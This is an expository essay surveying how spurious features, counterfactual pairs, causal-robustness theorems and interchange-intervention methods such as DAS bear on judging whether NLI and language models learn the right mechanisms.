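*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single word should reveal the label in a language-understanding task. It defines a competency problem as one in which every label is equally likely given any one feature, so the answer depends entirely on how features combine. It counts any correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive film reviews, because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. A model that relies on "amazing" is therefore using a spurious feature, yet it gets the pair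 right when an editor replaces the word with "dreadful". Under Kaushik and colleagues' causal definition, "amazing" isn't spurious in such a review, because changing it changes the correct label.

The competency standard is very hard to meet. In a simple model of biased writing with two labels, writers discard an item with probability r if it pairs a certain word with the "wrong" label. Of the remaining items with that word, a fraction 1/(2 − r) have the favoured label, or two thirds if r is one half. In SNLI, even "to" and "for" are detectably associated with neutral items, and "there" and "near" with entailment.

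Such associations also affect models. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group, though models like this are not normally used on single words.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that a feature can correlate with the label without having a causal effect on it, and that the reverse is also possible. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change the verdict. If the descriptions "was great", "wasn't great", "was terrible" and "wasn't terrible" are equally common, neither "wasn't" nor "great" predicts the verdict on its own, but changing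 either one reverses it.

Both words cause the label here, so neither standard gives a reason to distrust "wasn't" more than "great". Eisenstein concludes that calling a feature spurious requires knowledge of the task. His example also suggests a better test, which is to score the model on all four pairs of descriptions that differ in one word. A model that answers "negative" whenever it sees "wasn't" and "positive" otherwise is perfectly consistent on edits that turn "was great" into "wasn't great", but it gets only that one of the four pairs right.

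The model's mistake is to treat a cause of the label as sufficient for it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) uses the probabilities of causation to separate such causes from purely spurious features like "pizza". The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would have been different without a feature, given that both the feature and the label are present. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, given that both are absent. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction, but it isn't sufficient. For example, "A dog is barking at a man who is not smiling" still entails "A dog is barking". According to the paper, features with a high probability of necessity are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones.

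Counterfactual pairs can easily hide this mistake, because editors keep only the edits that change the label. If every inserted "not" in a test set produces a contradiction, a model can treat the word as sufficient for contradiction without lowering its score. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues measured how often edits to each word changed the label in two of the contrast sets from 2020. The median was 43% for words in BoolQ questions and 100% for words in film reviews, where every edit reversed the verdict. They recommend that about half of edits change the label, based on a theory that makes strong independence assumptions.

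*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) formalizes the claim that a model doesn't rely on a feature. In its definition, Z is something that shouldn't influence a prediction, and X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Label-preserving edits that change Z test this property, while counterfactual pairs try to hold Z fixed. Inferring invariance from a high score on counterfactual pairs therefore means drawing a conclusion about edits that the test didn't include.

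The invariances a task requires depend on how its data came about. For SNLI and MultiNLI, workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, so the label causes the text. The output of a predictor that is invariant to Z must then be independent of Z among items with the same label. When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. In that case, if Z and the label have a common cause and there is no selection effect, the output must be independent of Z overall. The two conditions generally conflict, and a predictor can satisfy the right one without being invariant.

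Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. On MultiNLI, Z indicated whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The penalty that matched the data's causal structure greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, with little loss of overall accuracy. The other penalty didn't help. In a test on clothing reviews, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

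Complete invariance isn't always desirable. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to the customer's enthusiasm must also ignore the detail that the enthusiasm produced, even though detail is useful in every domain. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor doesn't always have the best worst-case performance across domains. Someone has to decide which features a model should use before a score can show whether it uses them.

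### When robustness does require a causal model

A proof in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) is the best support for inferring causal structure from a high score. It shows that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof covers classification and doesn't depend on the agent's design or training.

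The agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. A local intervention changes one variable using a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing it at a value or reversing it. The agent is told which intervention occurred and must choose well without further training. Regret is the difference between the agent's average score and the best possible average score.

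If regret is zero under every local intervention and every random mixture of them, an observer can recover the full causal graph and probabilities for all variables that affect the score. If regret is small, the observer recovers an approximation, which may miss weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The result holds for almost all environments where the agent's decision does not influence the variables that determine its score and the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities.

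A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. An agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a patient has a disease, and it first guesses "no". An observer then tells the agent that, with probability q, an intervention has given the patient the disease. If the probability of disease was originally p, it is now q + (1 − q)p, and the agent should switch to "yes" when this exceeds one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2.

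The observer can repeat this while fixing another variable, such as smoking, at each of its values. Suppose the agent switches at about 0.44 when the patient is made a non-smoker and at about 0.17 when the patient is made a smoker. The probability of disease must then be 0.1 for the non-smoker and 0.4 for the smoker, so smoking causes the disease in this environment.

Compare these requirements with the tests that Chen and colleagues ran on the model trained on DISCO's data alone.

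| | Theorem | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Every local intervention, and every mixture, on a complete set of variables | One label-changing edit per pair, in 8,642 pairs |
| Variables | Precisely defined, including all common causes | Not defined |
| Performance | Close to the best possible under every change | Both answers right in 48% to 67% of pairs, depending on the set |

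A few thousand edited sentences fall far short of the theorem's conditions, and a perfect score on them would change only the last row. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of changes requires some causal knowledge, though less than a complete causal model. This supports the weaker inference that a model that handles many unfamiliar kinds of edit has probably learned part of what determines the label.

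The theorem also requires the best policy to vary across domains. But if a text fully determines its gold label and the labelling convention never changes, the same answers are best in every domain. NLI comes close to this, so a system could answer correctly everywhere without modelling how photographs and instructions led workers to write their sentences. It would have learned the task's causal structure (which properties determine the label), but not the causal model of the data that the theorem describes.

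*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which considers only immediate results can be optimal without learning how its actions change the environment. The paper suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge. Labelling one sentence pair at a time may require rather little, which is another reason to interpret high scores cautiously.

Even where the theorem applies, the agent has learned causal structure only in a limited sense. Richens and Everitt show that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, so its policy contains the same information as a causal model. They don't show that the agent stores such a model in any recognizable form, which would require evidence from interventions on a network's internal states.

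### Making a change and undoing it

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes double counterfactual consistency, a test of causal reasoning that needs no gold labels. A model answers a question, changes the question and answers it again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers match. The model does all of this in one response, usually after seeing a few examples.

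In one problem, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, correctly answered that 25 are OLED. It then generated a scenario in which a promotion sold five more smart TVs within the same total, leaving 20 OLED TVs. When it cancelled the promotion, its answer returned to 25, so it passed.

Lin and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models scored higher on accuracy than on double counterfactual consistency, which the researchers take as a sign of memorization. On CruxEval, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. Both scores were low on the harder MATH problems. The researchers conclude that the test measures something other than accuracy, since a model can pass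 by giving the same wrong answer at the start and the end.

The third answer doesn't have to depend on the second being correct, though they say it does. Undoing the change restores the original question, which the model can answer from scratch. If Phi-4 had answered that the promotion left 99 OLED sets, its final calculation would still have started from 40 televisions and reached 25. A model that ignores every change also passes. The models that answered 3/4 to both the original and the altered ant puzzle would pass by answering 3/4 a third time. A classifier that always answers "neutral" gets 100% on the new test and zero on counterfactual pairs, so the new test lacks even the guarantee that the zero-score proof provides.

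A model can also pass by copying its first answer, which is still visible when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this risk when the test is used as a training reward, and recommend stopping training early. To show what can happen otherwise, they deliberately trained a Llama model for too long. The correct answer to the original problem was 0, but the model answered 55, then "cannot be determined", then 55 again, which counts as consistent. Using separate prompts would prevent direct copying, but a model that gives the same answer regardless of changes to the problem would still pass.

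A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to memorization. In another problem, Phi-4 correctly worked out that a child had received 14 bouncy balls. It then changed the total number of toys from 62 to 70 and got 22. When it had to undo that change, it restored the total but also changed the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, and got 16. Each answer is right for its question, so Phi-4 went wrong only in writing the last question. Errors like this, rather than memorization, could explain some of the gap on GSM8K.

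The method can improve a model's answers if the model retries until its first and third answers agree, which took about four attempts on average. This helped most of the models on altered GSM8K problems, but results on altered programs were mixed. The comparison models gave only one answer per question, so some of the gain may come from keeping answers that recur, which can raise accuracy without any counterfactual question.

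The obvious fix is to check the second answer against a gold label. The original question and its changed version would then form an ordinary counterfactual pair, except that the edit would come from the model being tested, and its edits might be limited to the kinds it handles well.

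## What can experiments inside the model add?

Two programs could label NLI items in which the hypothesis repeats the premise with one noun changed, such as "The children are holding flowers" and "The children are holding plants". The first works out whether the new noun is more general, stores the result, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". The second checks for "not" first, then follows one of two separate procedures, each with its own way of comparing nouns. Both programs always give the same answers, so no set of counterfactual pairs could distinguish them. Interfering with the stored comparison would distinguish them, because it would change the first program's answers on sentences both with and without "not", while the second program has no comparison that both kinds of sentence share.

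To interfere with a language model in this way, researchers need access to the numbers it computes internally, so outsiders can do this only with models whose developers have released them.

### Presence and use

For each word or part of a word, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a vector. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from one of these vectors. If a probe can distinguish singular subjects from plural ones, the vectors contain that information, but the model may never use it.

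*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a copy of a language model with one extra neuron. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender from it perfectly, yet the copy would behave exactly like the original.

### Copying a state from one run to another

An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses a piece of information. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, applied it to items like those above. Their proposed causal model has one internal variable, which records whether the hypothesis's noun is more general or more specific than the premise's. Without "not", a more general noun means entailment and a more specific one means neutral. With "not", the answers are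 reversed. The test works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as "The children are not holding plants" and "The children are not holding flowers". The second noun is more specific, but "not" reverses the answer to entailment.
2. Run it on a source input, such as "A man is walking a pug" and "A man is walking a dog". The second noun is more general, so the answer is again entailment. Save the vector for "dog" at the layer where the network is thought to store the variable.
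3. Run the base input again, but replace the vector for "flowers" at that layer with the saved one. Let the later layers run as usual.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction. The variable now has the value "more general" and the sentence still contains "not", so the answer should change to neutral.

Neither ordinary run gave "neutral", so the intervention can't have succeeded by copying an answer. If the saved vector had carried the source's answer rather than the relation between the nouns, the output would have stayed at entailment. Using the two members of a counterfactual pair as base and source is often less informative because their answers differ. A switch to the source's answer could mean that the vector holds either the proposed variable or the answer itself.

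Researchers repeat the test with many inputs and measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the output matches the prediction. A causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if some mapping links its variables to the network's internal states so that corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. In practice, researchers usually test only values that real inputs can produce.

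A variable may occupy only part of a vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns which directions to copy. If the rows of a matrix Q are these directions, at right angles and of length 1, the new state is

(I − QᵀQ) · base state + QᵀQ · source state.

The first term removes the base's component along the chosen directions, and the second adds the source's.

### MoNLI: negation inside BERT

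Geiger and colleagues built the MoNLI dataset by replacing nouns in SNLI sentences with more general or more specific ones. Each replacement produces two items, one for each order of the original and edited sentences, with one labeled entailment and the other neutral. Of the 2,678 items, 1,202 contain "not". The table shows accuracy after training on SNLI and after further training on some of the items with "not".

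| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI after further training | "Not" items after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so BERT's 2.2% means it almost always answered as if "not" were absent. Its SNLI training data had few examples that could have taught it otherwise, since only 38 have a negation in both sentences. But also training it on MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the results.

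The further training and its test used different nouns, so memorizing noun pairs wouldn't have been enough to do well. If the test contains both orders of each sentence pair, BERT's score of 90.0% implies that it got both orders right for between 80% and 90% of pairs. Yet a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, scored higher. Geiger and colleagues consider such results weak evidence about internal structure and went on to examine the retrained BERT.

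The researchers examined 36 vectors from BERT, covering the two nouns and a marker at the start of the input at each of the model's 12 layers. Probes could recover the relation between the nouns from 34 of the vectors and the final answer from 32. To check that the probes weren't memorizing, the researchers also trained them on random labels, which a probe should fail to learn unless it memorizes. Even with this check, the results ruled out almost none of the 36 locations.

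The researchers ran trial interventions at all 36 locations and chose the third-layer vector for the hypothesis's noun. They ran about seven million interventions there, one for every pair of items, and searched for groups of items in which every intervention had the predicted effect. The largest had 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. If interventions had changed the output at random, even one group of more than 20 items would have been extraordinarily unlikely.

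This is good evidence that the vector acts as the proposed variable for some items. But the four groups cover at most 245 of the 2,678 items, or 9%, and the largest group involves only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. Judging by BERT's accuracy alone, we would have expected a much more general mechanism. Such a mechanism may still exist, because the search wasn't exhaustive and BERT could store the relation elsewhere for other items or in only part of a vector.

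### Predicting which answers are right

If a model's success depends on an internal mechanism, checking whether that mechanism is working should help predict which of the model's answers are right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The five tasks were picking out the right person in a sentence (IOI), deciding whether a price falls within a range (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and following instructions (UnlearnHP).

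Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions. In the IOI prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The relevant variable is whether the answer is the first or the second person named, and DAS finds where the model stores it. The method then copies that part of the model's state from a new prompt into runs on prompts the model has already answered correctly. If the variable is "first" in the new prompt, each of those runs should now give the first name in its own prompt. The more often this works, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

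Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to recognize the variable's possible values from the same part of the state. A new state that doesn't clearly match any value suggests a wrong answer.

The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence in its output and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They changed each task in two ways that should not affect how it is solved, such as replacing dollars with lira. The score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows four of the ten changed tests, with the best of four confidence scores for each.

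| Test | Model accuracy before and after the change | Confidence | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, prompt reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

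Counterfactual simulation had the best score on eight of the ten tests, and its average was 13.84% above earlier baselines. On unchanged PriceTag prompts, the last-token probe scored higher, at 0.955 against 0.907. Changing the currency lowered the probe's score to 0.627 but the simulation's only to 0.856. The probe had evidently learned a spurious feature that accompanied right answers in the original format.

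The method depends on knowing how to read the model's answer. A version that used only the first few output tokens scored 0.624 on the currency test and 0.655 on the reworded UnlearnHP prompts, no better than confidence. The method also requires a causal model of the task, and for MMLU the researchers had only a very incomplete one. Finally, a variable can strongly affect the output and still predict correctness poorly. This happened with some states in early layers, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

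These results support the idea that internal mechanisms matter for generalization. They don't show that a model with high consistency on counterfactual pairs has the right mechanism, because Huang and colleagues predicted whether single answers were correct.

### When a failing model has the right features

A low score can also mislead. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained classifiers on data in which a spurious feature usually accompanied the label. They then retrained only the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer, on a small dataset without that association. The table shows average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, where a group is the set of examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious feature.

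| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |
| Waterbirds (land or water bird) | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |

Since the earlier layers didn't change, they must already have encoded the information that the new layer used. A separate test on bird images supports this. When every training image of a waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background, the classifier scored 38.4% on its worst group. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, it scored 94%.

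The additive model from the previous section shows how this applies to pairs. It gave the deciding cue a weight of 0.8 and the spurious cue 0.9, and its consistency was zero. Reducing the spurious cue's weight to 0.5 changes the two totals from 1.7 and 0.1 to 1.3 and −0.3, so the model gets both answers right with the same features. BERT's improvement on MoNLI doesn't establish that its features stayed the same, because further training could have changed them as well as their weights.

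A new last layer is a kind of probe, so its success shows that the needed information is present, not that the original model relied on it. The method also doesn't always work. In images that paired an easy digit with a harder photograph, Kirichenko and colleagues couldn't recover the harder feature well when the digit always matched the label in training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer on medical data can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

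### Can the mapping do the work?

Causal abstraction needs a mapping between the network and the causal model, and a flexible enough mapping can itself create a match. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain conditions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it. These conditions include that the network's internal states preserve all the information in the input and can produce every output. A complex enough mapping can then compute any of the algorithm's variables from an internal state, and turn a changed value into a state that produces the required output.

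Their experiments also included networks that couldn't solve the task. With a nonlinear mapping, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on IOI. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. This accuracy therefore can't be evidence that the model had learned the algorithm.

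One response is to allow only linear mappings, as DAS does. In the same Pythia model, linear mappings matched the algorithm well only after training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But this restriction assumes that models store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that assumption. It states that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat symbols do so.

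Another response is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear mapping's accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will generalize. Holding out names serves the same purpose as holding out a type of edit when training on counterfactual pairs.

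### Right answer, wrong pathway

Even a linear intervention can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can happen when the intervention copies a combination of two directions. The first correlates with the feature but doesn't affect the output. The second is normally dormant but can change the output when it takes unusual values. The intervention uses the first to set the second. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push states outside their natural range, and propose a training penalty that keeps them closer to it.

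*Parasite Features* shows that the affected direction needn't be dormant. In the earlier example of a language model with an unconnected gender neuron, suppose that the neuron is −3 for a man and +3 for a woman. Another direction controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive ones "are". The model's state is then (−3, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (3, −1) for "The woman next to the counter". Copying only the component along the diagonal between the two directions from the woman's sentence to the man's removes (−2, −2) and adds (1, 1), by the formula above. The new state is (0, 2), so the verb becomes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron can't affect anything.

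Ordinary outputs would expose this mistake, because the model writes "is" after both subjects. But if every woman in the test sentences were part of a plural subject, exposing it would require separate edits to gender and number, which is a good reason to use behavioural tests alongside interventions. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS also finds such false features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

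Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to the 2023 paper that an intervention isn't misleading just because it uses directions that normally have no effect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off after an intervention to see whether the intervention's success depended on them.

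When DAS was trained with pathways that pushed single neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. Measuring how unusual the altered state was didn't reliably identify these cases. A better check reran the later layers while keeping each neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If the effect disappeared, the intervention had probably used an unnatural pathway. The check worked well when single neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

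In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed this check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on subject-verb agreement failed it in one setting, where the search couldn't use the direction DAS had found earlier or the main directions of variation. Liu and Chen treat these failures as candidates for wrong mechanisms, not confirmed cases. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring, but they don't cover pathways made of unusual combinations.

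### Pairs and mechanisms in the same model

Experiments inside the model already commonly use minimal pairs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) copies internal states between inputs that differ only in the concept of interest, using Pythia and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It also compares Pythia checkpoints to see how the mechanisms develop during training.

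A study of this kind could report consistency for the same pairs, but only if it included pairs the model gets wrong. Liu and Chen, for example, keep only prompt pairs that the model answers correctly by a clear margin. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but the mechanism they find may not apply to the other pairs. If a model's consistency is 60%, a mechanism verified only on the pairs it answers correctly leaves the other 40% unexplained.

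Experiments inside a model could help explain why it fails on some pairs. Suppose it misses a premise edit from "woman" to "person". If a probe can still detect the change in the model's internal state, the model may be giving that information too little weight. Researchers could also copy in an internal state from a similar item that the model answers correctly. If that corrects the answer, the later layers can use the information, and the problem probably arises earlier.
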